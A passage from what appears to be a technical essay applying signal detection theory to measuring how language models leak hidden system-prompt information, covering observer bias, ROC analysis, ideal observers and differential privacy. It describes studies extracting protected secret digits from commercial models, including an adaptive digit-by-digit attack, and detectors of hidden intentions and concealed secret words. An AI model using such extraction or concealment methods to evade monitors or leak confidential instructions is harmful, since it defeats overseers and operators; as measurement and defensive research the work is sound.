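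Graded answers can help even without harder items, because two recommendations that an observer rejects may still get different ratings. Chen and colleagues already have the data for this, since their observers gave a confidence from 0 to 100 with every decision. Decision and confidence can be combined into one scale from "accept, certain" to "reject, certain". The area under the ROC curve for this scale, calculated separately for each account, would show whether good and bad recommendations became harder to tell apart.

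The published averages don't show whether Qwen's confidence ratings would be useful for the ROC curve. Its mean confidence was 94.4 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one, so a manager could not use low confidence to spot its mistakes. The important comparison for the curve is between its confidence in wrong rejections and its confidence in correct ones, and Chen and colleagues do not report the latter. If Qwen is about 94% confident in everything, its ratings will add little.

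Dong and colleagues avoided the problem by using the probabilities that a model assigned to its possible answers. They trained four models to be more likely to act, then tested them on benchmarks about when to use a tool or ask a question. On When2Tool, Mistral-Small-24B already had a hit rate near the ceiling, so the training only added false alarms, and accuracy fell by about ten points. The AUC from the answer probabilities changed by no more than 0.02. This is good evidence that the training did not reduce the model's sensitivity, and the yes-or-no answers could not have provided it.

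### Reversed questions and the preference for "no"

Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had opposite tool habits, with criteria of +0.76 and −0.64 and balanced accuracies of 65% and 64%. These figures imply that Gemma called the tool in about 40% of the cases that needed it and 10% of those that didn't, while Phi called it in about 86% and 58%. Their d' values are roughly 1.0 and 0.9. Moving each criterion to the midpoint would raise balanced accuracy to about 69% for Gemma and 67% for Phi, and any further gain would require greater sensitivity.

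A criterion can also include a preference for one of the answer words, and the reversed wordings used by Dong and colleagues show how large that preference is. Each question describes a situation and a tool, such as a very dry room and a humidifier, and asks whether using the tool is wise. A fixed rule scores how much the tool would help, from −3 to +3. The criterion τ is the score at which a curve fitted to the model's answers crosses 50% yes. A reversed question might ask whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "no" favours using it.

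If *t* is the model's threshold on the evidence and *b* is its preference for the word "no", then

τ (normal question) = *t* + *b*

τ (reversed question) = *t* − *b*

The threshold is therefore the average of the two results, and the preference is half the difference between them.

Qwen3.5-27B and phi-4 both look cautious on the normal question, with criteria of +3.07 and +1.45. On the reversed questions, Qwen's criterion averages −3.41 and phi-4's +2.93. Qwen's threshold is therefore −0.17, close to neutral, and its preference for "no" is 3.24. For phi-4, the threshold is 2.19 and the preference is −0.74, a slight leaning toward "yes" that had hidden some of its caution. (Values beyond 3 lie outside the range of the questions, so their exact size means little.)

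The same method works with c in a leakage test. The evaluator asks on half the trials whether a reply was written with the note, and on the other half whether it was written without it. Suppose an observer with a d' of 1 has a c of 0.5 on the first question. It catches 50% of the replies written with the note and raises false alarms on 16% of the others. On the second question, "no" counts as "with the note". If c is −0.3 there, the figures are 79% and 42%. The observer's threshold is the average of the two c values, 0.1. Its preference for "no" is half their difference, 0.4, which makes it seem strict under the first wording and lax under the second.

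*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) uses a related correction in a test for deception, combining results from opposite forms of a question so that a preference for "yes" or "no" cancels out. But a fixed preference for the word "reject" can't explain the audit results, because it would be present with or without the assistant's account, and Qwen's false alarms rose from 58% to 96% with the answer words unchanged.

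### Unequal variance and d_a

The calculations so far assume that evidence varies equally whether or not the hidden state is present. That is doubtful for leakage, because some replies written with the note will make it obvious and others will reveal nothing, as happened with the secret words in stories. Replies written without the note don't have this source of variation.

Let the evidence have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 when the hidden state is absent, and a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ when it is present. For a criterion *k* on this scale,

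F = Φ(−*k*)

H = Φ((μ − *k*)/σ)

Eliminating *k* gives

z(H) = μ/σ + (1/σ) z(F)

A graph of z(H) against z(F), called a *z-ROC*, is therefore a straight line with slope *s* = 1/σ. Under equal variance the slope is 1 and the intercept is d'. A slope below 1 means that evidence varies more when the hidden state is present, and d' then depends on the criterion. The measure *d_a* corrects for this by expressing the distance between the means in units of an average of the two standard deviations (the square root of their mean square):

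d_a = √(2/(1 + *s*²)) × [z(H) − *s* × z(F)]

When the slope is 1, d_a equals d'. It is also still related to forced-choice performance, because the AUC is Φ(d_a/√2). The table shows an observer with μ = 2 and *s* = 0.6 applying four different criteria to the same evidence.

| False-alarm rate | Hit rate | d' | d_a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 2.0 | 1.46 |
| 16% | 73% | 1.6 | 1.46 |
| 50% | 88% | 1.2 | 1.46 |
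| 84% | 96% | 0.8 | 1.46 |

An evaluator who calculated d' from yes-or-no answers would think the strict observer was more than twice as sensitive as the lax one. The same effect could also account for part of the change in Qwen's audit results. With a slope of 0.6, a pure criterion shift that raised z(F) by 1.52 would lower d' by 0.61, or two fifths of the observed fall.

A single yes-no test gives only one point on this line, so an evaluator needs ratings to find the slope. For the CT scans in the first ROC example, the line through the strictest and loosest points has a slope of 0.72 and gives a d_a of about 1.94, though there were too few scans to rule out a slope of 1.

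Cacioli measured slopes for three small language models answering trivia questions. The evidence was the average log-probability of the words in the model's own answer, and the test was how well this separated right answers from wrong ones. Dividing the log-probabilities into 20 bins gave the equivalent of a 20-point confidence scale. Over 168,000 trials the slopes ran from 0.52 to 0.84, with the lowest values in the two models trained to follow instructions. In studies of human recognition memory, the usual figure is about 0.80. (Cacioli prints the formula for d_a with *s* multiplying z(H), which is correct only if *s* is the reciprocal of the slope.)

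These results are also a reason to be cautious about d_a, which still assumes normal distributions. Cacioli reports a d_a of 1.97 for Mistral-7B and 1.39 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and concludes that Mistral discriminates better. But Llama has the higher AUC, 0.773 compared with Mistral's 0.713. If the normal model fitted well, Mistral's AUC would correspond to a d_a of only 0.80. Mistral's d_a also changed considerably when Cacioli grouped the data into bins of equal count, while its AUC was stable. The AUC is the safer measure when the two conflict like this.

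Confidence ratings are useful only if the observer uses enough of the scale. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring the metacognition of AI*, asked three models to rate their confidence on a five-point scale, and on one task Mistral-Medium-2508 used almost only two of the points. Answer probabilities are usually better than ratings when the model's provider makes them available.

### Telling the observer that a secret exists

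Holtzman and West told their observer that both writers had secret words and had been ordered to hide them, and added, "Look for the subtle fingerprint of concealment." This prompt cannot bias the observer toward yes in a forced-choice test, where yes is not an option, but it would strongly do so in a yes-no test.

A prompt can influence the observer by implying how common secrets are or which error is worse, or by describing what to look for. The first two should affect mainly the criterion. Servajean and Servajean warned models that one of two answers was risky to give. In all three of their tasks, GPT-5's criterion moved by more than 0.6 from neutral in whichever direction avoided the risky answer. When the task was to detect whether someone had deleted a "the" from a sentence, GPT-5's d' also differed by about 40% between conditions.

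Small changes to a prompt can matter as much as warnings. In the test on AI-written texts, *Represented but misread* found that including a sentence about the share of AI texts moved c by 0.42 on average, and reversing the order of the answer options moved it by 0.78. These changes moved d' by only 0.13 and 0.16. Instructions to be strict or lenient don't always work as intended. When Cacioli gave models a conservative prompt, the criterion moved by at most 0.11 while d_a fell by 0.11 to 0.25, and the models refused to answer up to a tenth of the questions.

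Telling a model what to look for can also have a large effect on its bias. Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, had four models judge 700 true and false statements using seven psychological theories of lying. Given a theory that liars avoid details anyone could check, the models called 32% of statements truthful. Given a theory that people are honest by default, they called 88% truthful. Accuracy ranged only from 51% to 59%.

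Markowitz and Levine conclude that the theories changed the models' bias but had little effect on their ability to tell which statements were truthful. Accuracy is a poor measure of that ability when bias varies so much. When half the statements are truthful, an observer with 57% accuracy has a sensitivity (d') of 0.35 if it calls 50% of them truthful and 0.77 if it calls 88% truthful. The theories may therefore have changed sensitivity more than the accuracies suggest.

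Hit rates can be misleading when comparing leakage across tests that prompt the observer differently. Suppose one laboratory uses a neutral prompt, and its observer detects the note in 60% of the replies written with it, with a false-alarm rate of 20%. Another laboratory tells its observer that the chatbot is hiding something, and gets a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 40%. The d' is 1.09 in both tests, so the chatbots leak equally under the equal-variance model, but reporting only the hit rates would make the second look much worse.

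Bias also distorts estimates of how common something is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) measures a judge's two error rates on examples that people have labelled, then uses them to correct its overall score. In terms of hits and false alarms, if the judge says yes to a share *p* of all cases, the true share is

(*p* − F)/(H − F)

The correction removes the bias on average, but it multiplies any sampling error in *p* by 1/(H − F). For Qwen in the restaurant audit, that factor was about 2.4 without an account of the assistant's checks and 25 with the fullest account. With the fullest account, a one-point error in the share of recommendations Qwen rejected would become a 25-point error in the estimated share of bad recommendations.

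## Protected numbers and the best possible observer

Each d' in the experiments so far measures how well one observer did, and a better observer might have found more information in the same outputs. Statistical theory gives an exact limit on how well any observer can do with those outputs, and the limit is easy to calculate for simple outputs such as random digits.

### The ideal observer

Suppose an output x has probability P₁(x) when the hidden state is present and P₀(x) when it is absent, and the two situations are equally common. If the observer says yes to x, it gains a correct answer in ½P₁(x) of all cases. If it says no, it gains one in ½P₀(x) of them. The best rule is therefore to say yes whenever P₁(x) is larger, which means whenever the likelihood ratio P₁(x)/P₀(x) is above 1. The *ideal observer* follows this rule for every output and is right with probability

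½ Σ max[P₁(x), P₀(x)] = (1 + TV)/2

where TV is the *total variation distance* between the two distributions:

TV = ½ Σ |P₁(x) − P₀(x)|

The accuracy formula holds because the larger of two numbers is their average plus half the difference between them. TV is also the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. One such event is "the observer says yes", so no observer's hit rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by more than TV.

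If one situation is more common, or one kind of error is worse, the cut-off moves from 1 to the β of the earlier rule, but the likelihood ratio is still the best evidence to use. Dong, Roth and Su (2019) note in *Gaussian Differential Privacy* that, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a test using this ratio has the highest possible hit rate for any given false-alarm rate.

Suppose a model's secret digit is equally likely to be 3 or 7, and the model prints random digits, choosing evenly among the nine that are not the secret. An observer who sees a 7 knows that the secret is 3, and vice versa. Any other digit is equally likely in both cases, so the observer can only guess. A single digit reveals the secret with probability 1/9, so the ideal observer is right with probability 1/9 + ½ × 8/9, or 55.6%. The chance that none of *n* digits reveals the secret is (8/9)ⁿ, so the total variation distance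 (TV) between the two cases is 1 − (8/9)ⁿ.

| Digits seen | TV | Best yes-no accuracy | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 55.6% | 0.605 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 84.6% | 0.953 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 95.3% | 0.996 |

The ideal observer's one advantage over an ordinary reader is knowing that the model never prints its secret. A reader who expected the model to print its secret more often than other digits would score 15.4% with ten digits, for the same reason that GPT-5.4's observer scored 8.8% on stories.

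The last column comes from a limit on the AUC, which *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) derives for detectors of machine-written text:

AUC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

The hit rate can be at most the false-alarm rate plus TV, and at most 1. On an ROC plot, these two limits cut off a triangle in the top left corner with two sides of length 1 − TV. The area below them is 1 − (1 − TV)²/2, which equals the expression above.

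The ideal observer reaches this limit exactly in the digit example, but falls short of it when the evidence is normally distributed. At a d' of 1, for example, TV is 0.38 and the limit is 0.81, but the ideal observer's AUC is 0.76. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) treats the limit as the AUC of the best possible detector, which is correct only in special cases like the digits.

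Processing the output cannot raise the best possible accuracy or AUC. If an observer works from a translation, a summary or a table of word counts, the processing and the observer together form a rule for answering yes or no from the original output, and the ideal observer already uses the best such rule. Processing can still help a real observer. A person might miss that a list of 200 digits contains no 7, but will see it at once in a table of counts.

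### Evidence from many outputs

An observer who sees several outputs can combine them. Suppose each output gives normally distributed evidence, with a standard deviation of 1 and means that differ by d'. The ideal observer adds up the evidence from *n* independent outputs. The means of the two sums differ by *n* × d', and each sum has a standard deviation of √*n*, so

d' for *n* outputs = *n* × d' / √*n* = √*n* × d'

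The shop with the half-price phone was willing to accept a d' of 0.25 for a single reply, which corresponds to 55% accuracy. A competitor who collected 16 independent replies would have a d' of 1 and be right 69% of the time. With 100 replies, d' would be 2.5 and accuracy 89%.

*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) provides a test of this formula. Amram told a small open model, Olmo 3 7B Instruct, that it loved either owls or trains, and had it continue sequences of numbers. The observer, the base version of the same model, calculated how probable each sequence was after a description of an owl-loving assistant and after a description of a train-loving one. Its AUC for one sequence was 0.62, which corresponds to a d' of 0.43. Multiplying that d' by √30 predicts an AUC of about 0.95 for thirty sequences, and Amram measured 0.96.

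The formula underestimates accuracy for the digits. Accuracy from one digit is 55.6%, which converts to a d' of 0.28, so the formula predicts a d' of 0.88 for ten digits, or 67% accuracy. The true accuracy is 84.6%. The prediction is too low because most digits give no information about the hidden state and a few identify it with certainty, so the evidence is far from normally distributed. An evaluator who measures leakage from one output and extrapolates can therefore underestimate what an observer will learn from many. Outputs may also depend on each other, as replies in the same conversation do, and the formula then usually overestimates the gain from additional outputs.

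*Efficiency* measures how much of the available evidence an observer uses:

efficiency = (observer's d' / ideal observer's d')²

*Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making* defines efficiency as the square of the ratio between the observer's d' and the ideal observer's d', which is the standard definition in vision research. The ratio is squared because d' grows with √*n*, where *n* is the number of outputs. An observer with half the ideal d' has an efficiency of 25%, and the ideal observer could match it with a quarter of the outputs. Interpreting efficiency as a fraction of the data in this way assumes that the evidence is normally distributed. An observer who looked at only one of the ten digits would use a tenth of the data, but its efficiency would be about 2%.

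Efficiency can also depend on task difficulty. In an example for hearing, *Seeing and Hearing a Word* calculates that a listener with 100% efficiency at a d' of 3 would have only 33% at a d' of 1. An efficiency measured on obvious leaks may therefore not apply to faint ones.

The ideal d' is rarely known for language models, but it must be at least as high as any real observer's d'. With thirty sequences, Amram's base model had a d' of about 2.5, so the ideal d' is at least that high. When Amram simply asked GPT-4.1 to decide which prompt had produced the numbers, it had an AUC of 0.68, or a d' of 0.66. GPT-4.1's efficiency was therefore at most about 7%.

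### Eight models with protected numbers

Fairoze and colleagues tested real models in a situation much like the digit example. They put a random secret of one, two, four or eight digits in the system prompt of eight commercial models, with an order never to reveal it, hint at it or encode it. All eight refused when asked for a secret directly, in 160 attempts. Fairoze and colleagues then sent harmless requests, such as "list 20 random two-digit numbers" or "write a recipe with exact measurements", and tried to work out the secret from the replies. (The same work also tests whether replies reveal facts about a user's life.)

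The observers were mostly *decoders*, small language models that Fairoze and colleagues trained on replies from the model under test. For each model and secret length, they drew 1,000 secrets and collected ten replies to each request. They trained the decoders on 80% of the secrets and kept 10% for the final test. These are the best results for each length:

| Secret length | What the decoder had to name | Best results | Chance |
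|---|---|---|---|
| 1 digit | The secret | 100% for six models, 99% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 37% for GPT-5.4 nano | 10% |
| 2 digits | The whole secret | 100% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1% |
| 2 digits | Each digit | 99.5% for GPT-5.4, 98.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 94.5% for Grok 4 | 10% |
| 4 digits | The whole secret | 82% for Opus, 44% for Gemini Pro | 0.01% |
| 8 digits | Each digit, on average | 41% for Gemini Pro | 10% |
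| 8 digits | The first digit | 100% for Gemini Pro, over 30% for seven of the eight models | 10% |

The 82% for Opus came from an *adaptive* method, in which the attacker guesses one digit at a time. After guessing that a secret starts with 73, for instance, the attacker asks for 100 random four-digit numbers that all start with 73 and reads the third digit from the reply. Fixed requests recovered 44% of the secrets from Opus. With Gemini Pro, the adaptive method recovered 23% of the secrets, compared with 44% for fixed requests.

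The digit example suggests why narrower requests can help an attacker. If a model avoids only its exact four-digit secret, a list of 100 numbers reveals almost nothing, because any particular number would appear in only about one list in a hundred. An attacker who knows three of the digits can request only numbers that match them, which leaves the model ten to choose from. Each should appear about ten times in the list, so a missing one is easy to notice.

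The decoder identified the first digit of Gemini Pro's secret every time. Avoiding the exact secret cannot explain this, because leaving out a single eight-digit number would change the share of numbers starting with the same digit by only about one part in ten million. Gemini Pro must have changed its choice of first digits or something else about its replies.

Fairoze and colleagues put Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano in a "resistant tier" that never exceeds chance for secrets of four or more digits. But Grok 4.1 Fast is one of the seven models for which a decoder named the first digit of eight-digit secrets over 30% of the time. Averaging over digits can hide this leak. If a decoder names the first digit 30% of the time and guesses the other seven, its average accuracy over all eight is 12.5%, close to the 10% expected by chance.

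### Choosing the best of many results

For each figure in the table, Fairoze and colleagues chose from 18 standard requests, several kinds of decoder and different numbers of replies, and reported the combination that worked best. This is a sensible way to describe a determined attacker, but choosing the best of many test scores also favours scores that were high by luck.

On 100 test secrets, a decoder that has learned nothing would name the first digit correctly about 10% of the time. The best of 18 such decoders would typically score 16%, and the best of a hundred about 18%. GPT-5.4 nano's best result for the first of eight digits was 19%, so it may not leak at all at that length. The other seven models scored too far above 18% for luck to explain. The evaluator should choose the best decoder on one set of secrets and score it on another, as with the decision to reverse an observer's answers.

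Short secrets raise a different problem because they have so few possible values. Fairoze and colleagues drew their 1,000 two-digit secrets from only 100 possible values, and all 63 values in the test set had also appeared in training. The decoder could have learned the patterns for each value separately, without learning a general rule. A real attacker could do the same by trying all 100 values in advance, so 100% is a fair estimate of the danger to a two-digit code.

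The figures are much lower for values the decoder did not see in training. In a separate experiment whose prompts also contained other numbers, decoders recovered 38% of unseen two-digit secrets from Opus and 54% from Gemini Pro. Without the extra numbers, a decoder tested on ten unseen secrets correctly identified 43% of the digits for Opus and 70% for Gemini Pro. Repetition matters much less for the longer secrets, because only five of the 98 four-digit test values and none of the eight-digit ones had appeared in training.

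### Perfect recovery with two bits of uncertainty

Fairoze and colleagues also report how uncertain the decoder remained about the secret, in bits. A two-digit secret has 100 equally likely values, so an observer who knows nothing has log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, of uncertainty. An observer who is certain of the right answer has none. They calculate the remaining uncertainty from the probabilities that the decoder gave to the true digits:

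remaining uncertainty = average of −log₂ (probability given to each true digit), added up over the digits

For Opus, the lowest figure was 2.06 bits, even though a decoder had recovered every secret. The two results may come from different decoders, but if 2.06 is the lowest figure for any of them, the perfect one had at least that much uncertainty. A figure of 2.06 bits means that the decoder typically gave the true secret a probability of about 24%. If its probabilities were accurate, it would be right far less than 100% of the time. The perfect decoder was therefore *miscalibrated*, because it put the right answer first every time but greatly understated how likely that answer was to be right.

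Grok 4 is a more extreme case. Its decoder named 94.5% of the digits but, according to the published figure, still had 5.21 of the original 6.64 bits of uncertainty. A decoder that names a digit correctly 94.5% of the time can have at most 0.48 bits of uncertainty about it on average, or 0.96 bits for two digits. This limit comes from Fano's inequality and assumes that the wrong digits are as unpredictable as possible. Grok 4's replies therefore revealed at least 5.7 bits about the secret, four times the 1.4 bits that the published figure implies.

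Miscalibration can also work in the opposite direction. In a test of differently worded instructions, the decoder for GPT-5.4 nano had more than 10 bits of uncertainty, well above the 6.64 of an observer who knows nothing. A decoder gets such a score by being confident in wrong guesses, though Fairoze and colleagues call the resistant models "anti-informative" on this evidence. The decoder named only 4% to 6% of the digits correctly, below the 10% expected by chance, but the test had only ten secrets, or twenty digits, and random guesses would get at most one of twenty right 39% of the time. The evaluator could correct the decoder's probabilities using a separate set of secrets before calculating the uncertainty. This would make the bits comparable between models without changing which digit the decoder ranks first.

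### Suppression

Fairoze and colleagues propose that the secrecy instruction itself causes the leak, because a model that must protect a number avoids printing it. They define *suppression* as

1 − (how often the model prints the secret / how often it would by chance)

A suppression of 1 means the model never prints the secret, as in the digit example, and 0 means it prints the secret as often as any other number. For two-digit secrets, suppression was 0.63 for Opus and 0.69 for GPT-5.4.

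Ranking the eight models by suppression gives almost the same order as ranking them by leakage, with a rank correlation of 0.95. Most of this correlation comes from the difference between models that leak a lot and models that barely leak. Among three leaky models the correlation was 0.50, but three models are too few to interpret. GPT-5.4 had higher suppression than Opus but leaked less by the decoder's measure, which is the remaining uncertainty in bits. Some of the ordering may therefore also reflect how well calibrated each decoder was.

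The experiment with other numbers in the prompt is better evidence, because it compares numbers within the same model. Decoders recovered the protected number far more often than chance from four of the six models tested, but recovered the unprotected numbers no more often than chance. Opus printed the unprotected numbers 2 to 11 times as often as the protected one, and Gemini Pro never printed the protected one. The leak is therefore specific to the protected number.

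The wording of the instruction also affected how many of Opus's digits could be decoded. A decoder trained on replies under the standard instruction identified 64% of them when the prompt contained a long, formal confidentiality policy, but only 5% when it just said "Keep it private". Fairoze and colleagues conclude that stronger instructions cause more leakage. That fits the suppression they measured, but they did not retrain the decoder for each wording, and one trained on replies to the short instruction might find leakage that this one missed. The wording made little difference for Gemini Pro, where the decoder identified 66% to 71% of the digits under all five versions.

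Besides being suppressed, a secret number can affect the other words in a reply. Fairoze and colleagues gave six of the models a one-digit secret and 178 requests from real users, then deleted every digit from the replies. From the remaining words, a decoder identified Opus's secret 61% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's 79% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Decoders trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance, so the result does not come from a flaw in the scoring. A filter that blocked the secret number, or even every number, would not stop this leakage.

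A model that printed its secret too often would also leak, but its suppression would be negative. This may explain some of the results for OLMo-3-32B-Think, an open model that Fairoze and colleagues tested at four stages of training. The decoder's uncertainty about a two-digit secret fell from 2.91 bits for the base model to 1.37 bits after the last stage. They interpret this drop as a sign that training models to follow instructions increases leakage, but the base model's replies already revealed more than half of the secret's 6.64 bits before that training.

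### Computing the likelihood ratio directly

Fairoze and colleagues had to train decoders because they could see only the text of the replies. An evaluator who has the writer's token probabilities can sometimes calculate the likelihood ratio itself. A language model generates text one token at a time, so the probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Taking logarithms turns the likelihood ratio into a sum:

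log likelihood ratio = Σ [log P(token | prompt with the secret, earlier tokens) − log P(token | prompt without it, earlier tokens)]

The evaluator runs the writer twice on the same reply, once with each prompt, and adds up the differences in token log-probability. The sum is a log-likelihood ratio. An observer that uses it is the ideal observer for those two prompts, so no other observer can be more accurate. In Amram's experiments, the writer's ratio could perfectly separate a model that loved owls from one that loved eagles with ten number sequences. With the base model as the observer, the AUC was only 0.84 even with thirty sequences.

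The calculation needs exactly the right model and prompts. When Amram reworded the calculation's prompts without changing their meaning, the AUC for a single answer fell by 0.09 to 0.28. Using another company's model was worse. In one experiment, Olmo answered everyday moral questions under a prompt that gave it a secret desire to harm the user. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had the exact prompts but reached an AUC of only 0.61 with thirty answers, while Olmo's base model reached 0.94 with a short description of each prompt. The evaluator must also account for anything done to replies after the model writes them. For example, Amram filtered out suspicious answers, and the token probabilities do not include the filter's effect.

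Outsiders can sometimes get the probabilities through a company's programming interface. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes a method that worked with OpenAI's interface at the time. The interface let users raise the score of any token, so they could find how large a boost a token needed before the model chose it and use the size of that boost to calculate the token's probability.

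An outsider rarely knows the prompt, though. A competitor who suspects that the shop's instructions include a note about a sale doesn't know the note's wording or what else the instructions say. The true P₁(x) is then an average over every prompt the shop might have written, weighted by how likely each one is. The competitor can approximate this average with a few plausible prompts, but the result is no longer an upper bound on how well any observer can do.

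Hidden reasoning is an obstacle even for someone who has the prompt. Many models write a long chain of reasoning before they reply, and users see only the reply. Its probability is then

P(reply) = Σ P(reasoning) × P(reply | reasoning)

where the sum covers every chain of reasoning that the model could have written. There are far too many to add up, and an average over a sample can be badly wrong if the few chains that make the reply likely are missing from it. In the number experiments, Gemini Pro wrote about eight times as many tokens of hidden reasoning as of visible text, while Opus wrote none. With access to its probabilities, an evaluator could calculate the ratio for Opus but only estimate it for Gemini Pro.

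### Guarantees that cover every observer

When nobody can compute the ideal observer's score, a test gives only a lower limit on leakage. If one decoder recovers 82% of the secrets, the ideal observer can recover at least that many (apart from sampling error), but if a decoder recovers none, a better one might still recover some. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves a similar result for tests of what a model can do. An evaluator that cannot tell two replies apart must give both the same verdict. A test can therefore show that a model draws a distinction, but without the model's cooperation it cannot show that the model is unable to. A second evaluator helps only if it can tell apart some replies that the first cannot.

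An upper limit must come from how the system produces its output. *Differential privacy* is a mathematical standard for such limits. It was designed for databases and requires published results to be almost equally likely with or without any one person's record. For the shop's chatbot, the two cases would be a prompt with the note and the same prompt without it.

Dong and colleagues state the guarantee as a limit on what an observer can do. A system satisfies *μ-Gaussian differential privacy* if telling the two cases apart is at least as hard as telling whether a single number came from a normal distribution with mean 0 or mean μ, when both have a standard deviation of 1. In terms of hits and false alarms, every observer must satisfy

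1 − H ≥ Φ(−z(F) − μ)

Taking z of both sides and rearranging gives

z(H) − z(F) ≤ μ

The left side is d', so no observer's d' can exceed μ. This limit applies to people, trained decoders and models not yet built, and it doesn't require the evidence to be normally distributed. It also applies to an observer who reads the evidence backwards, so d' can't be below −μ.

| μ | Highest possible accuracy at equal odds | Assessment by Dong and colleagues |
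|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | Reasonably private |
| 1 | 69% | Borderline |
| 3 | 93% | Basically not private |

The cap grows with the number of outputs, just as d' does. If a system gives *n* outputs and each satisfies the guarantee with μ, together they satisfy it with √*n* × μ. The shop's tolerance of 55% for single replies corresponds to a μ of 0.25. To hold a competitor who collects 100 replies to the same limit, the shop would need a μ of 0.025 for each reply.

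For a single number, the system can meet the guarantee by adding normally distributed noise with a standard deviation equal to the largest effect the secret could have on that number, divided by μ. If the hidden note could change the chatbot's delivery estimates by up to two hours, a μ of 0.25 would require noise with a standard deviation of eight hours. That much noise would make the estimates nearly useless.

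Text needs a different method, such as *DP-Fusion* (Thareja, Nakov and colleagues, 2025), which runs the model on the prompt with and without the sensitive words, then chooses each token from a blend of the two sets of probabilities. The blend gives as much weight as possible to the probabilities computed with the sensitive words, while staying within a set distance of those computed without them. The guarantee uses a measure of distance other than μ, but it also limits what any observer can learn.

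In the digit example, the model prints each digit 10% of the time when it has no secret, and never prints the secret digit when it has one. If it blends these two distributions equally, it prints the secret digit 5% of the time, which reduces TV from 0.10 to 0.05. Suppose an ideal observer knows which digit might be the secret and has to tell from one printed digit whether the model is protecting it. With the blend, the observer would be right 52.5% of the time instead of 55%.

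For every token, this protection requires running the model once for each group of sensitive words and once without any of them. Someone must also label the sensitive words correctly, which is easy for a code number but difficult for most of what people want to keep private. As *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) points out, language has no natural unit of sensitive information, and an observer can still infer anything that stays the same in both versions of the prompt. For example, if the shop's instructions also mention a large delivery of phones next week, an observer could still expect a sale even when the note about it is hidden. *DP-MIND* (2026) adds that existing methods do not address the problems of very long prompts, which can now exceed a million tokens.

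A test is still useful when there is a guarantee, because the system may not work as designed. If the shop's developers claim a μ of 0.25 and an observer achieves a d' of 0.8 on enough independent replies, either the software has a fault or one of the assumptions is false. If the observer achieves 0.2 instead, the test and the guarantee together show that the best possible d' is between about 0.2 and 0.25.

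## How the observer's strength changes the leakage estimate

When DeepSeek V3.2 reads its own stories about secret words, it matches the word to the right story 77.6% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 does so 86.7% of the time with the same stories. For Claude Sonnet 4.6's stories, accuracy falls from 70.5% when Sonnet reads them to 56.7% when DeepSeek does. Each comparison uses the same texts, so the differences come entirely from the reader. The shop with the half-price phone would accept up to 57% in forced choice, so Sonnet's score just passes with DeepSeek as the observer but fails by more than 13 points with Sonnet as its own observer.

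### The same stories read by different models

Holtzman and West had Opus and DeepSeek read the *don't reveal* stories from their five main models. The d' values below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Writer | Read by itself | Read by Opus | Read by DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.07 (77.6%) | 1.57 (86.7%) | 1.07 (77.6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.10 (78.1%) | 1.10 (78.1%) | 0.61 (66.7%) |
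| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.16 (79.3%) | 1.03 (76.7%) | 0.52 (64.3%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.76 (70.5%) | 0.59 (66.2%) | 0.24 (56.7%) |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.29 (41.9%) | −0.24 (43.3%) | 0.00 (50.0%) |

The Opus column and the DeepSeek column each use a single observer for all writers. The writers rank in the same order in both, with DeepSeek's stories the most revealing and Opus's second, about 0.47 lower with either reader. In the self-reading column, DeepSeek and Opus are almost level because DeepSeek's stories reveal more but DeepSeek is the weaker reader.

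The agreement between the two readers is good evidence about these particular stories but weaker evidence about the writers, because both readers saw the same fifteen stories by each writer.

Holtzman and West tried outside readers because they worried that a model might be unusually good at recognising its own secrets. The table also provides some evidence on this. For Opus and DeepSeek, the two self-reading values add up to 2.18 when each reads the other's stories and 2.17 when each reads its own, so on average they gain nothing from having written the stories. Llama and Sonnet each read their own stories better than Opus reads them, but they may simply be better readers. We can't tell, because neither read any other model's stories. The table lacks 12 of the 25 possible pairings of five writers and five readers.

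The gap between the two readers' d' varies by writer, so no single correction converts one reader's figures into the other's. Opus's d' is about 0.5 higher than DeepSeek's for three of the writers and 0.35 higher for Sonnet. The gap would have to be zero for a writer whose stories reveal nothing, because both readers would have a d' of zero.

Some of DeepSeek's weakness as a reader may come from the position bias described earlier. If it chose the first story in 76% of the balanced trials with Opus's stories, as it did in the single-order trials, its d' for those stories would be 0.86 rather than 0.61, which would close about half of the gap between the two readers.

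Research on lying suggests that experimenters who use human observers can worry less about who those observers are. *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* (Law, Jackson and colleagues, 2018) summarises a meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo of 247 samples of people judging truths and lies. Some senders were consistently easier to read than others (an estimated reliability of 0.67), but consistent differences between judges were small (0.13). Law and colleagues found the same when English speakers judged speakers of German. The same assumption would be a poor one for language models, which range from programs that run on a phone to the largest commercial systems.

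*Deceptively simple* (Wright, Berry and Bird, 2013) did find differences between judges. In the experiment, 51 adults took turns giving true or false opinions to a small group, and the researchers used signal detection measures to score each person as both a liar and a lie detector. The better liars were also better lie detectors. If language models are similar, self-reading is a particularly bad way to compare them, because a model that conceals more would also be judged by a better observer.

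### Does leakage rise with model size?

Holtzman and West also tested smaller models from two families. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, a rough measure of model size) showed no detectable leakage, while the 70-billion-parameter model scored 84%. Gemma 3 scored 59% at 4 billion parameters and 83% to 84% at 12 and 27 billion. They conclude that leakage rises sharply with size, probably because larger models attend better to the system prompt and write more varied text.

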